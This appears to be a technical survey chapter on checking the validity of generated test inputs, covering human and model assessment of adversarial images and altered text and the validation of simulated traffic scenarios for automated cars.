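An input is valid if a person can confidently label it, so the most direct check is to show it to people and ask. This is slow and costs money. The result depends on the question, who answers it and what the developer does when people disagree.

### What to ask, and whom

It often works well to give people the same task as the system being tested. Riccio and Tonella showed people generated digits and asked which digit was in each image, with "not a handwritten digit" as an eleventh option. Each answer shows whether the image is valid (the person picked any digit) and whether it kept its label (they picked the digit it started as).

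ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which is too many to list. Riccio and Tonella offered the original class, the class the classifier predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues listed the original class and the eight the classifier predicted most often. A short list may influence the answer, because someone looking at a reddish blob is more likely to say "pizza" if the word is in front of them.

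Weissl and colleagues, who asked about realism separately, named the object and let people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it was present.

The same approach works for text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), people read an altered passage and answered a question about it, or left the space blank if they thought there was no answer. The researchers compared the responses with the known answers, so nobody had to decide what "valid" means.

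Most of these studies recruit people through online platforms. Those people can judge images of digits, but only an expert can tell whether a snowy photograph of a power line still shows the fault, and only developers can say whether they would have thought of a test case themselves. In *System Test Case Design from Requirements Specifications* (2024), ChatGPT wrote test cases for ordinary software, and the software's developers judged them. They had already implemented 72.5% of the cases, considered another 15.2% valid but had not implemented them, and found that 9.7% did not apply.

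The developers may have thought of some of the cases in the 15.2%, since they said they had left those cases out because they were short of time or thought the features mattered less. The figure may therefore overstate how much of the data was unsupposable. It would be better to ask developers directly whether each case had occurred to them.

Researchers also need to catch people who answer without looking. Riccio and Tonella put one question with an obvious answer in each survey and discarded the answers of everyone who got it wrong. Someone picking at random from the question's 11 options would still pass one time in 11.

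Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test in *Adversarial GLUE*, which describes AdvGLUE, their benchmark of altered sentences. To qualify, workers had to get 85% of 20 practice examples right, which someone guessing between two options would manage about once in 780 attempts. Of the 100 workers who tried each task, between 33 and 70 passed. A test like this removes careless workers, but also careful ones who read the examples differently from whoever labelled them.

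### What to do when people disagree

Two people can easily agree about a borderline image by chance. If 80% of people would call an image valid, two people chosen at random will both call it valid 64% of the time, both call it invalid 4% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, they will still agree half the time.

Studies handle disagreement between assessors in different ways. Riccio and Tonella used two assessors per image and dropped the images they disagreed about. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* brought in a third person and took the majority answer. AdvGLUE required four votes out of five. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which covers Tibetan, kept a text only if every assessor gave it 4 or 5 for acceptability.

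If three of five people say that a zero with rabbit's ears is a digit, a simple majority rule keeps it and the stricter rules discard it. A strict rule is reasonable for a benchmark that will run automatically for years. But a developer looking for surprising inputs should keep the votes and check the split cases, which probably include some.

Asking more people only when the first two disagree also saves money. If two assessors judge each of 100 images and disagree on 32, asking three more people about those 32 brings the total to 296 answers, compared with 500 if five assessors judged every image.

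### 1,080 images and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella's study is useful because it had both people and validators assess the same images. Of the five generators they ran, DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, and SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models. The fifth, DeepJanus, turns a digit into an outline, moves the points that define the outline and redraws the digit.

Each generator made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and all except DeepJanus also made 20 ImageNet pictures. The classifier under test got all 1,080 images wrong, according to their original labels. To save computing time, every digit and house number started as a 5 and every ImageNet picture as a pizza. Two people assessed each image, and 220 people took part in total. The same images were also run through DAIV and SelfOracle, the validators that score how closely an image resembles the training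 data.

The two assessors agreed about the validity of 914 images and disagreed about 166. For the 914, Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with the assessors 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and all three tasks. They call this a good match.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people had called 819 of the 914 images valid. A program that accepted everything would have been right 90% of the time, or 88% if averaged in the same way as the 78%. Adding up the study's counts shows what the validators did with each kind of image:

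| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People called valid | 459 | 296 | 64 | 819 |
| DAIV wrongly rejected | 138 | 78 | 0 | 216 |
| SelfOracle wrongly rejected | 60 | 47 | 0 | 107 |
| People called invalid | 19 | 70 | 6 | 95 |
| DAIV correctly rejected | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| SelfOracle correctly rejected | 0 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

People could read 216 of the 256 images that DAIV rejected and 107 of the 136 that SelfOracle rejected. On ImageNet, both validators scored 87% without rejecting anything, because most of the images were valid.

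Even the correct rejections are mostly a side effect of the validators rejecting nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. These images account for all 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections and 30 of DAIV's 40. People agreed on whether 76 of the images were readable, and judged that 46 were. Of the study's 65 other invalid images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

For DeepXplore's handwritten digits, filtering with either validator increased the share of invalid images. People agreed on 93 of the digits, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. Both validators accepted all 18 invalid digits and rejected most of the valid ones. Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to the backgrounds, which were often not completely black. DAIV kept 28 of the 93 images, which raised the invalid share from 19% to 64%.

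Two of the paper's tables conflict. In one, SelfOracle accepted 85% of DLFuzz's digits, but in the other it accepted all 99 on which people agreed. If the 85% figure is right, SelfOracle wrongly rejected at least 14 more digits than the table above shows.

For these images, using no filter would have matched people's judgements more often than using this one, though other thresholds would have given other results. A developer who reads only "78% agreement with humans" could conclude that the filter improves a test suite. Anyone reporting a validator's accuracy should also report how many invalid cases it caught and how many valid ones it wrongly rejected.

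### The images that drop out

Most of the disputed images were house numbers, which are small, blurred and sometimes include part of the next digit. The results for all 500 were:

| Generator | Both said valid | Both said invalid | Disagreed | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 52 | 16 | 32 | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 70 | 3 | 27 | 50% |
| SINVAD | 67 | 7 | 26 | 9% |
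| Feature Perturbations | 61 | 14 | 25 | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 46 | 30 | 24 | 9% |

If the developer drops the 32 disputed DeepXplore images, 52 of the remaining 68 are valid, or about 76%. But the valid share of all 100 images could be anywhere from 52%, if every disputed image is invalid, to 84%, if every one is valid.

It also hides how weak the agreement was. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are common statistics that correct for agreement by luck:

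κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The assessors agreed on 68% of DeepXplore's house-number images. They also answered "valid" 68% of the time (136 of 200 answers). Two people answering "valid" at random at that rate would agree on 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56.5%, of the images. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.68 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or roughly 0.26. Wang and colleagues treat 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

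Dropping disputed images also makes the comparison with validators easier than real use. It keeps the images that two people found clear and removes many borderline ones, where a developer would most like help. The study does not show how the validators would do on the disputed images, and since each had only two assessors, who disagreed, there is no settled answer to compare the validators with.

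Maryam and colleagues also used two assessors per image, but they included disputed images in the total when calculating the share that were valid. In one test, assessors agreed that 73 of 99 digits from a VAE were valid, which the paper reports as 74%. The other 26 include both rejected and disputed images. Calculated this way, the rate for DeepXplore's house numbers would be 52% instead of 76%, so rates from the two studies are not comparable.

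### When the right answer changes

The last column of the table matters even more than validity to a developer who wants to count mistakes. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label, so the generators' expected answer was wrong for most of them.

Validators can accept images that no longer show the intended digit. SINVAD generated 100 house-number images that were meant to show fives and that the classifier supposedly got wrong. Both validators accepted all 100. People judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of those were still fives. Across all five generators, people confirmed about 114 of the 500 images as valid fives.

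For handwritten digits, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus kept the original label on 92% to 99% of their valid images, while the two generators that use generative models kept it on 54% to 58%. Changing a latent value can produce more unusual images than changing pixels, but it can also turn a 5 into a valid 6. For ImageNet, every generator kept at least 83% of labels.

Changing the generative model does not solve the problem for every task. Maryam and colleagues used a diffusion model for all of theirs, and the results with the larger of two step sizes varied widely:

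| Task | Images the classifier got wrong | People agreed were valid | Valid and kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Nearly all the teddy bears were valid pictures of something, but people saw a teddy bear in only about half of them.

A test whose label has changed is still usable if the developer replaces the label with the one people gave. For example, if people read an altered 5 as a 1, a classifier that returns 7 has made a real mistake. Counting only the images that kept their label would miss that mistake, so the count of 114 confirmed failures may be too low. Assessors have to look at the image anyway, so saving the digit they chose takes no extra work.

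### Ambiguous inputs and disputed inputs

People can disagree about an image because it has more than one correct answer or because they aren't sure it belongs in the task at all. For the first case, Weiss and colleagues define an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the real probability that x belongs to c. This ambiguity doesn't depend on the classifier, and even an ideal expert would be unsure which class is right.

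In their ultrasound example, a sharp scan may not contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer. Such a scan is ambiguous, and the best response is a probability that the patient and doctor can use to decide on further tests. An ordinary photograph has no correct label, so it is invalid and the program should refuse it.

Suppose ten people look at two smudged digits. Five read the first as a 3 and five as an 8. Everyone accepts that it is a digit, so it is probably ambiguous. Five read the second as a 3 and five say it is not a digit, so its validity is disputed. Riccio and Tonella's rule would always count the first as agreed valid, because both assessors would choose some digit. It would drop the second about half the time, when the two assessors disagreed about whether it is a digit.

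The first image is a good test of whether the system reports low confidence. For the second, someone has to decide whether the system must read writing that bad. An "unsure" option like the one Weissl and colleagues offered does not distinguish the two cases, since a person who picks it may be torn between a pizza and a pie or may see only a blob.

People can also disagree because they lack the knowledge to judge a case. If ten members of the public split evenly over a scan that every radiologist would read the same way, the scan is clear to people trained to read it, and the developer should have asked radiologists.

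### Altered text

Label changes are just as common in text, where replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The most widely quoted figure comes from AdvGLUE, for which Wang and colleagues used a range of attack methods to alter sentences until language models got them wrong, then filtered the results. They state that around 90% of the alterations either changed the sentence's meaning or misled people too.

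Their tables confirm that about 90% were discarded, but people did not do most of the discarding. One automatic filter removed any sentence that fooled one of three models without fooling the others. Another removed sentences in which more than 15% of the words had changed. People saw only what was left. For the attacks that alter single words, the averages were:

| Task | Removed automatically | Removed by people | Share of the sentences shown to people that they removed |
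|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 77.6% | 12.0% | 53% |
| Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 80.8% | 13.6% | 71% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 77.4% | 13.1% | 58% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 82.1% | 12.5% | 70% |
| Do these two questions mean the same? | 84.7% | 10.3% | 68% |

Whether a sentence fools a second model has nothing to do with whether it makes sense, so many of the discarded sentences may have been fine. People in the study rejected between about half and 70% of the sentences they saw, which is still a lot. But *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* repeats the 90% figure as the share that changed the meaning or divided the assessors, so a reader would think it came from human judgments.

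The voting rule also removes some good sentences. At least four of five workers had to agree, and their answer had to match the original label. On unaltered sentence pairs from the second task in the table, a qualified worker matched the official label 80.4% of the time. If workers' errors are independent, the chance that at least four of five match it is

0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 ≈ 0.75

so about a quarter of ordinary, unaltered pairs would fail. In practice, errors probably cluster on the hard pairs, but some loss is certain. Even a majority vote differed from the official label for 15% of these pairs.

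Of the film reviews they were shown, people removed a much larger share of those with substituted words than of those with typos, because a typo is easier to understand than a wrong word. They removed 65% of the reviews from SememePSO, which looks up substitutes in a database of word meanings, and 22% of those from TextBugger, which adds typing errors such as "hu ge" for "huge".

Some sentences that passed are still odd. In one review, an attack changed "less funny" to "smaller funny". Readers can tell that the review is negative, so it keeps its label, but hardly anyone would write that phrase.

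Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about both. They showed 378 people short film and service reviews that nine attacks had altered by replacing words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and never two versions of the same one. For each review, they chose whether it was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Here are the results for four of the attacks:

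| Reviews | Given the original label | Suspected of being computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Altered by FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Altered by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Altered by Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also did this for 11% of the unaltered ones. The alterations therefore probably account for about 17 percentage points. The unaltered reviews are the most useful part of the design because without them a developer would attribute all 28 points to the alterations.

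Keeping the label did not guarantee that a review looked natural. Reviews altered by Kuleshov nearly always kept their label but raised the most suspicion of the four methods. BAE's raised less suspicion, but people labelled them little better than by guessing. BAE may have reversed the meaning of some reviews and left others neither positive nor negative, but the questionnaire had no "neither" option to distinguish them.

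Changing more words made people more suspicious but did not affect whether they gave the original label. An automatic limit on the share of words changed, like AdvGLUE's 15%, may therefore do little to preserve the original labels. A grammar checker could not replace people either. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people who saw them alongside the originals found new errors in 40.6%.

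Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural text makes a poor attack because a phishing email, for example, has to convince its reader. Naturalness matters less when testing a review classifier, because real customers write clumsy reviews, and people were suspicious of a fifth of the genuine ones.

More recent tests of language models have the same trouble with altered inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) altered inputs in ways that should have a known effect on the answer and reported a failure when a model responded differently. Evaluators checked 967 of the reported failures by hand and found that 62% were genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration.

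### Language models as assessors

Several recent projects use models for this checking. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) filters altered text in two steps. First, a model scores whether the original and altered versions each imply the other. Both directions matter because "she bought a red car" implies "she bought a car", but not the reverse. Such models often miss bad grammar, so the second step uses a language model to measure how much more surprising the altered text is than the original. Subtracting the original's score avoids penalising a sentence that was difficult to begin with.

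A developer can also give a general-purpose model the same instructions as a human assessor. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model judged whether altered text kept its meaning, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people.

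By that measure, the model was as good as a second person. But the result shows that people often disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. A model cannot closely match two people who disagree with each other, so developers should report how often people agree with each other alongside how often the model agrees with them.

Validators can agree closely with people about images, but the level of agreement can depend on how the validator is asked. For *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of image generators, 41 people answered 365 questions about generated pictures, with three people on each question. A model that reads both images and text matched the majority's pass-or-fail verdict 95.3% of the time. On 117 questions that required finding evidence in the picture, it agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time when made to base its answer on evidence.

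A validator's errors may also be biased in one direction, which averaging over more cases would not correct. *DifFRACT* (2026) used a model to label pictures from experiments on how image generators work. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with each annotator about as often as they agreed with each other. In an experiment on removing reflections, which had one annotator, agreement was only 63%. Within one group of 85 pictures from that experiment, the annotator judged that the reflection was gone in 44, while the model judged that it was gone in only 16.

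Asking several models may not help either. The three models that *GenOlympiad* compared agreed with one another more than 96% of the time, but this agreement is reassuring only because the researchers had also checked one of the models against people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found misleading agreement among three models that scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but their scores followed a shared pattern that did not match the human consensus. Scoring legal reasoning is very different from reading digits, but the same thing could happen wherever models learn from similar data.

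People aren't always better judges than models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested both on finding flaws in AI-generated images. The best human scored about 73% overall, compared with about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 84% for Gemini 3 Pro. However, a flawed image can still be valid, because validity is defined by what people can recognise. A model may well be better than a tired crowd worker at noticing a sixth finger, but a person can still recognise the hand. A model that spots more flaws could therefore agree with people less about which images are valid.

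When inputs must follow exact rules, a language model can write a program to check them instead of judging each input itself. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for programming problems, uses a language model to read each problem and write a short program that accepts or rejects inputs based on their type, range and other limits. People can inspect the program and challenge it.

Pictures have no such rules, but a developer can still get more out of a small number of human judgements. Ghobari and colleagues trained a validator on several measures of how an altered image differs from the original. They used active learning, in which a program selects the examples for people to label next, typically those it classifies with the least confidence. With the same amount of human work, their validator reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier methods. The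 active learning step alone improved accuracy by 7.5%. People spend their time on the borderline images, which Riccio and Tonella's method removed.

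## Checking simulated traffic scenarios

A simulated traffic scenario lasts several seconds and contains moving vehicles, so it can go wrong in more ways than a picture of a digit. A van might slide sideways in a way no real van can, or move realistically but do something no driver would do. The simulated camera might show a van that the simulated laser sensor misses. Even a scenario without these problems might end in a crash that nobody could have avoided. Developers need a separate check for each problem, because a scenario that passes one check can still fail another.

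### One cut-in, four checks

Suppose a generator produces a cut-in scenario, in which a van moves in front of an automated car. The car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a dry road, with a barrier on its left. The van is in the lane to the car's right and keeps a constant forward speed of 15 metres per second. When the van starts to leave its lane, it is 20 metres ahead of the car and moving sideways at 1.8 metres per second.

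A van can move like this, so the scenario passes the physical check. To move sideways at 1.8 metres per second, the van has to point about 7° away from the lane direction. If it built up that sideways speed in 0.6 seconds, its tyres had to provide an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, well below the 7.6 that the Japanese guideline's model driver can reach when braking. If the generator had moved the van across a whole 3.5-metre lane in half a second, the tyres would have needed to provide at least 4 × 3.5 / 0.5² = 56 metres per second squared, almost six times the acceleration due to gravity.

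The behavioural check is whether a driver would do this. The sideways speed is at the top of the guideline's foreseeable range. The van is also much slower than the car, which would make sense with a queue in its lane but is odd on an empty road. A reviewer therefore needs to see the surrounding traffic as well as the van's path.

For the sensor check, the developer compares the simulated readings with the scene and with each other. A van 2 metres wide fills about 5.7° of the camera's view at 20 metres and 7.6° at 15 metres. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, should give the same distances at the same moments. If the camera and lidar readings don't match, a simulator error may have caused a crash. Developers who test only the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) and give it the exact position of every vehicle can skip this check.

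The last check is whether anyone could have avoided the crash. The car does not have to stop, only to lose the 10 metres per second by which it is faster than the van. The guideline's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 to start braking, so the gap has to be at least

10 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 10² / (2 × 7.6) = 11.5 + 6.6 = 18.1 metres

With a gap of 20 metres, the driver avoids the van with 1.9 metres to spare, assuming the brakes reach full force at once. With 15 metres, the driver hits the van, but a car that braked the instant the van moved would need only 6.6 metres. With 5 metres, even that car would crash, though one that had slowed down earlier would be safe. So whether a crash is avoidable depends on whose reactions the developer assumes.

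Simple formulas can hide this choice. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to write scenarios that make a simulated car crash. They call a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of room to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

At 25 metres per second, this gives 49.6 metres, far more than the car needs to slow to the van's speed. But the rule can also be too generous. In the 15-metre cut-in, a car that does not brake hits the van after 1.5 seconds. Two seconds before impact, the van is still in its own lane and the road ahead may be clear, so the rule could count the crash as avoidable even though the model driver would have crashed.

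Ghazal and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault. On average, about 60% of their simulated crashes counted as avoidable under this rule. The figure was 40% in one set-up and 80% in another that used a different speed policy for the car.

### Keeping hostile traffic plausible

A program can easily cause crashes by steering other vehicles straight at the automated car, but real drivers rarely do that. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which uses a model of normal traffic to keep the other vehicles' behaviour plausible.

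The traffic model is a VAE trained on recorded drives. Each vehicle has a latent value that determines its path over the next six seconds. STRIVE starts with a real scene and adjusts the latent values until a vehicle hits the car. It penalises unlikely latent values, large departures from the original scene, and collisions among the other vehicles or with the edge of the road. A "bicycle model", which treats each vehicle as having one front and one rear wheel, turns the predicted accelerations into movement and stops vehicles from sliding sideways.

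The recorded drives contained no crashes, so a strong penalty for unusual behaviour made crashes hard to produce. STRIVE therefore relaxes the penalty for vehicles that are close to hitting the car. If 90% of the attack is assigned to one van, the van's penalty has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a vehicle with no part in the attack. The learned model then has the least influence on the van, even though the van's behaviour most needs checking.

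The learned traffic model still helped. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a version that lacked it but kept the bicycle model, in scenes where both caused a crash. On average, STRIVE's attacking vehicles accelerated about half as hard as the other version's, and 10.8% of them left the drivable area, compared with 16.5%. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) criticises STRIVE and a later method for producing paths that are still too aggressive and ignore the map. Its own generator starts from a plausible moment of impact and works backwards.

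*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker more directly. Every half second, its traffic model ranks 3,969 possible moves, each a combination of acceleration and turning rate, and the attacker may choose only from the 20 most likely. But a series of individually plausible moves may still be implausible as a whole. Over eight seconds, the attacker makes 16 choices, and a driver who moved closer to the car every time would seem to be chasing it.

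The list of moves also includes some impossible turns, so a plausible model still needs a physical check. At 15 metres per second, the list's highest turning rate, 1.5 radians per second, would require a sideways acceleration of 22.5 metres per second squared, more than twice that of gravity. The traffic model would probably rank such a move low, but the bicycle model would not rule it out. The list also omits some realistic braking. It stops at 5 metres per second squared, whereas ordinary drivers averaged about 6.8 in the emergency stops cited by the Japanese guideline.

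### Filtering out crashes that nobody could avoid

A plausible attack can still leave the car with no safe way to respond. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) count a scenario as solvable if at least one way of driving would get through it safely. They warn that training on unsolvable scenarios can make a car overcautious, since nothing it does is rewarded. Because they can't test every way of driving, they use an expert driver program to identify solvable scenarios and train the scenario generator to prefer them.

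After STRIVE causes a crash, it keeps the other vehicles on roughly the same paths and looks for a path that would have let the car avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. It found such a path for 87% of the crashes it caused when a simple rule-based planner was driving the car.

This search uses information about the next six seconds that no driver would have. In the 5-metre cut-in, it could slow the car before the van had moved. *RiskStage* (2026) is stricter, keeping a scenario only if it finds an escape that begins after the other vehicle's attack starts and avoids the surrounding traffic. If the attack starts when the van begins to change lanes, this rule would reject the 5-metre cut-in but keep the 15-metre one.

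Keeping the 15-metre cut-in is reasonable, because an automated car may react faster than a person. But a developer should report such cases separately, since a car that fails them has not done worse than the guideline's careful human driver.

Developers should also avoid judging whether a scenario is solvable by whether the car they are testing can solve it. The rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues attacked could not change lanes, so it failed most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios whatever its settings. Discarding every scenario the planner failed would have removed the evidence of its main flaw.

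SaFeR is designed to prevent unsolvable scenarios during generation. It builds on *FREA* (2024), which uses a network to estimate the "largest feasible region", all the situations from which a car could still avoid a crash. If a move would push the car out of this region, SaFeR searches for another that would keep it inside or bring it back.

Cui and colleagues ran each scenario twice. In the first run, the car repeated its recorded path without reacting, which showed whether the attack would cause a crash. In the second, a planner drove the car and tried to avoid a crash. The results below are for scenes from Waymo's public driving data. In the last column, 0 means that the attackers' speeds were distributed exactly as in the recordings.

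| Generator | Crashes without a reaction | Solved by the planner | Speed mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR, 10 likeliest moves | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| SaFeR, 20 likeliest moves | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| SaFeR, 50 likeliest moves | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| SaFeR, 20 moves, no feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| Adv-BMT, an earlier generator | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |

Without the feasibility limit, the planner solved only about half of the scenarios. Allowing 50 moves instead of 20 added few crashes but made the attackers' speeds much less realistic.

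Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Adv-BMT's crashes were unavoidable, but the test shows only that one planner failed to avoid them. They also used that planner to generate some of the feasibility network's training data, which may favour SaFeR. A fairer test would use several planners that had no part in the training.

### Scoring simulated traffic against real driving

STRIVE and SaFeR both depend on a model of normal traffic, so developers need to check that model too. The best-known test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which defines realism as "matching the full distribution of human behavior" (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023).

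Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes how to score a program that receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Each scene has only one real future, so the scoring uses the 32 simulated futures to estimate how likely the real one was. If 8 of the 32 show a van moving at about the same speed as the real van at a given moment, the estimated probability of that speed is 8 / 32, or 0.25.

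The scoring covers ten features, including speed, collisions, distance to the road edge and running red lights. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

score = Σ w × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are one feature's probabilities across vehicles and moments, and w is the feature's weight. For example, probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5 combine to √0.125, or about 0.35.

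Ahmadi and colleagues report a score of 0.7867 for their own program, slightly above the 0.7858 in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (2026), Lu, Zhu and Wang list 0.3985 for vehicles that keep their speed and direction, and 0.8330 for the recorded driving itself. The second figure comes from a 2024 paper, and the scoring rules have changed since then, but the best programs seem close to the practical limit. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

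Simulated traffic can get a high realism score and still be unrealistic in some ways. Ahmadi and colleagues, who trained their program to maximise this score, warn that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the metric. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the program with the highest realism score, 0.755, crashed more often than one that scored 0.725. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the challenge scores only selected road users, and adds a count of abnormal events among everything that moves.

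The score is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a scene has a 1% chance of leading to a dangerous cut-in, even a perfect simulator will produce none in 32 simulated futures about 72% of the time. A simulator that never produced dangerous cut-ins would look much the same in that scene. A good score therefore supports using a traffic model as a starting point, but not accepting a particular surprising scenario.

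Real traffic can look abnormal too. Lu and colleagues found that about 17% of road users in the recordings counted as off-road by the end of the eight seconds. A validator that rejected every scenario with someone off the road would reject a lot of real driving.

### Asking people and language models

Developers often judge generated scenarios by looking at them, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Their judgments can depend on their own driving experience. For *Text2Scenario* (2025), people rated 23 of 368 generated scenarios and gave them an average of 0.95 for sensible driving. The raters agreed well on this, but less than on whether the scenarios matched their descriptions. *Text2Scenario* attributes the lower agreement to differences in the raters' driving experience. For example, someone used to traffic in Rome may accept a cut-in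 that a driver from rural Norway would call absurd.

Language models could rate far more scenarios. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave three models descriptions of vehicles' positions and speeds and asked whether each scenario was realistic. The researchers used 64 scenarios from a public collection and 512 variations, each made by changing one value by 1%. GPT-3.5 called them realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

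*A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 79.7%, Mistral Small 3.2 scored 73.6% and GPT-5 scored only 61.3%.

The researchers had classed every scenario as realistic, so the tests measure how often a model wrongly rejects a realistic scenario, but not whether it catches an unrealistic one. These figures are therefore not accuracy in the usual sense.

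Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the positions are map coordinates and a 1% change can be large. One vehicle in the researchers' example has a coordinate of about −273 metres, so a 1% change moves it 2.7 metres, most of the width of a lane. The researchers replayed all 512 variations and judged them still realistic, but a model reading a list of numbers might doubt some of them. A better test would include scenarios with known faults, such as impossible turns.

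### A tornado and an elephant

All these checks are easier with a recording to compare against, but the model behind Waymo's elephant and tornado scenes often produces scenes that have none. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, then trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's route, or describe a new scene in words.

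Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" in its announcement but describes no test of their realism. It may well run such tests without publishing them. Waymo does say that the most realistic scenes are those converted from ordinary dashcam videos, because they come from real footage.

The further a simulated scene departs from a recording, the less of it Waymo can check. If the model recreates a drive by one of Waymo's own cars, engineers can compare every camera image and lidar reading with the original. A dashcam video has no lidar readings, so engineers can't directly check the ones the model generates from it. They could instead give the model the camera images from one of Waymo's own drives and compare the lidar readings it generates with the real ones. If the simulated car takes a different route from the recorded one, they could compare the result with another drive along that route.

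There may be no recording of an elephant in front of a Waymo car, but engineers can still check parts of the scene. They could drive a car past an elephant at a safari park to see what the lidar records, and learn how elephants move in traffic from keepers and videos of escaped elephants. To judge whether a collision is avoidable, they can use the car's stopping distance, which requires no data on elephants. At 11 metres per second (about 25 mph), a driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger needs about 16 metres to stop.

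A simulated tornado is much harder to check. Engineers can measure how dust affects lidar and how strong crosswinds push a car, but they cannot safely record all of a tornado's effects together. A convincing video does not show whether the simulated wind pushes the car as a real tornado would, or how often such a scene occurs. Waymo's examples also include a tropical city "strangely covered in snow", which might be a freak event or something that could never happen.

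Such scenes can still be useful if the right response is clear. A car should not drive into a flooded street, even if the reflections on the water look slightly wrong. But if it drives in, engineers have to find out whether the car misjudged the flood or the simulator drew something that no longer looked like a flood to the car's sensors. Success is also hard to interpret, because a simulated elephant may be easier to detect than a real one in poor light.

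### Evidence that a simulator is credible

Regulators cannot inspect every generated scene, so they ask for evidence about the simulator. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles sets out principles for this "credibility assessment". The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and calculations are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the tests. Manufacturers have to compare simulated results with physical tests, find out which inputs affect the results most, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

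For the cut-in, a manufacturer could repeat the manoeuvre on a test track with a soft dummy van and compare the car's speed and distance from the van with the simulation. The manufacturer should also check how large an error in the simulation would change the result. In the 20-metre cut-in, the model driver has 1.9 metres to spare, and would crash if the brakes provided less than about 5.9 metres per second squared instead of 7.6. A simulator that overstated the car's grip by 30% could therefore show a pass when the real car would crash.

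A close match on a dry track supports the simulator's results for similar cut-ins, but not for heavy rain, let alone a tornado. A manufacturer can still use a tornado scene to look for faults, but passing it is poor evidence that the car would be safe in a real tornado.

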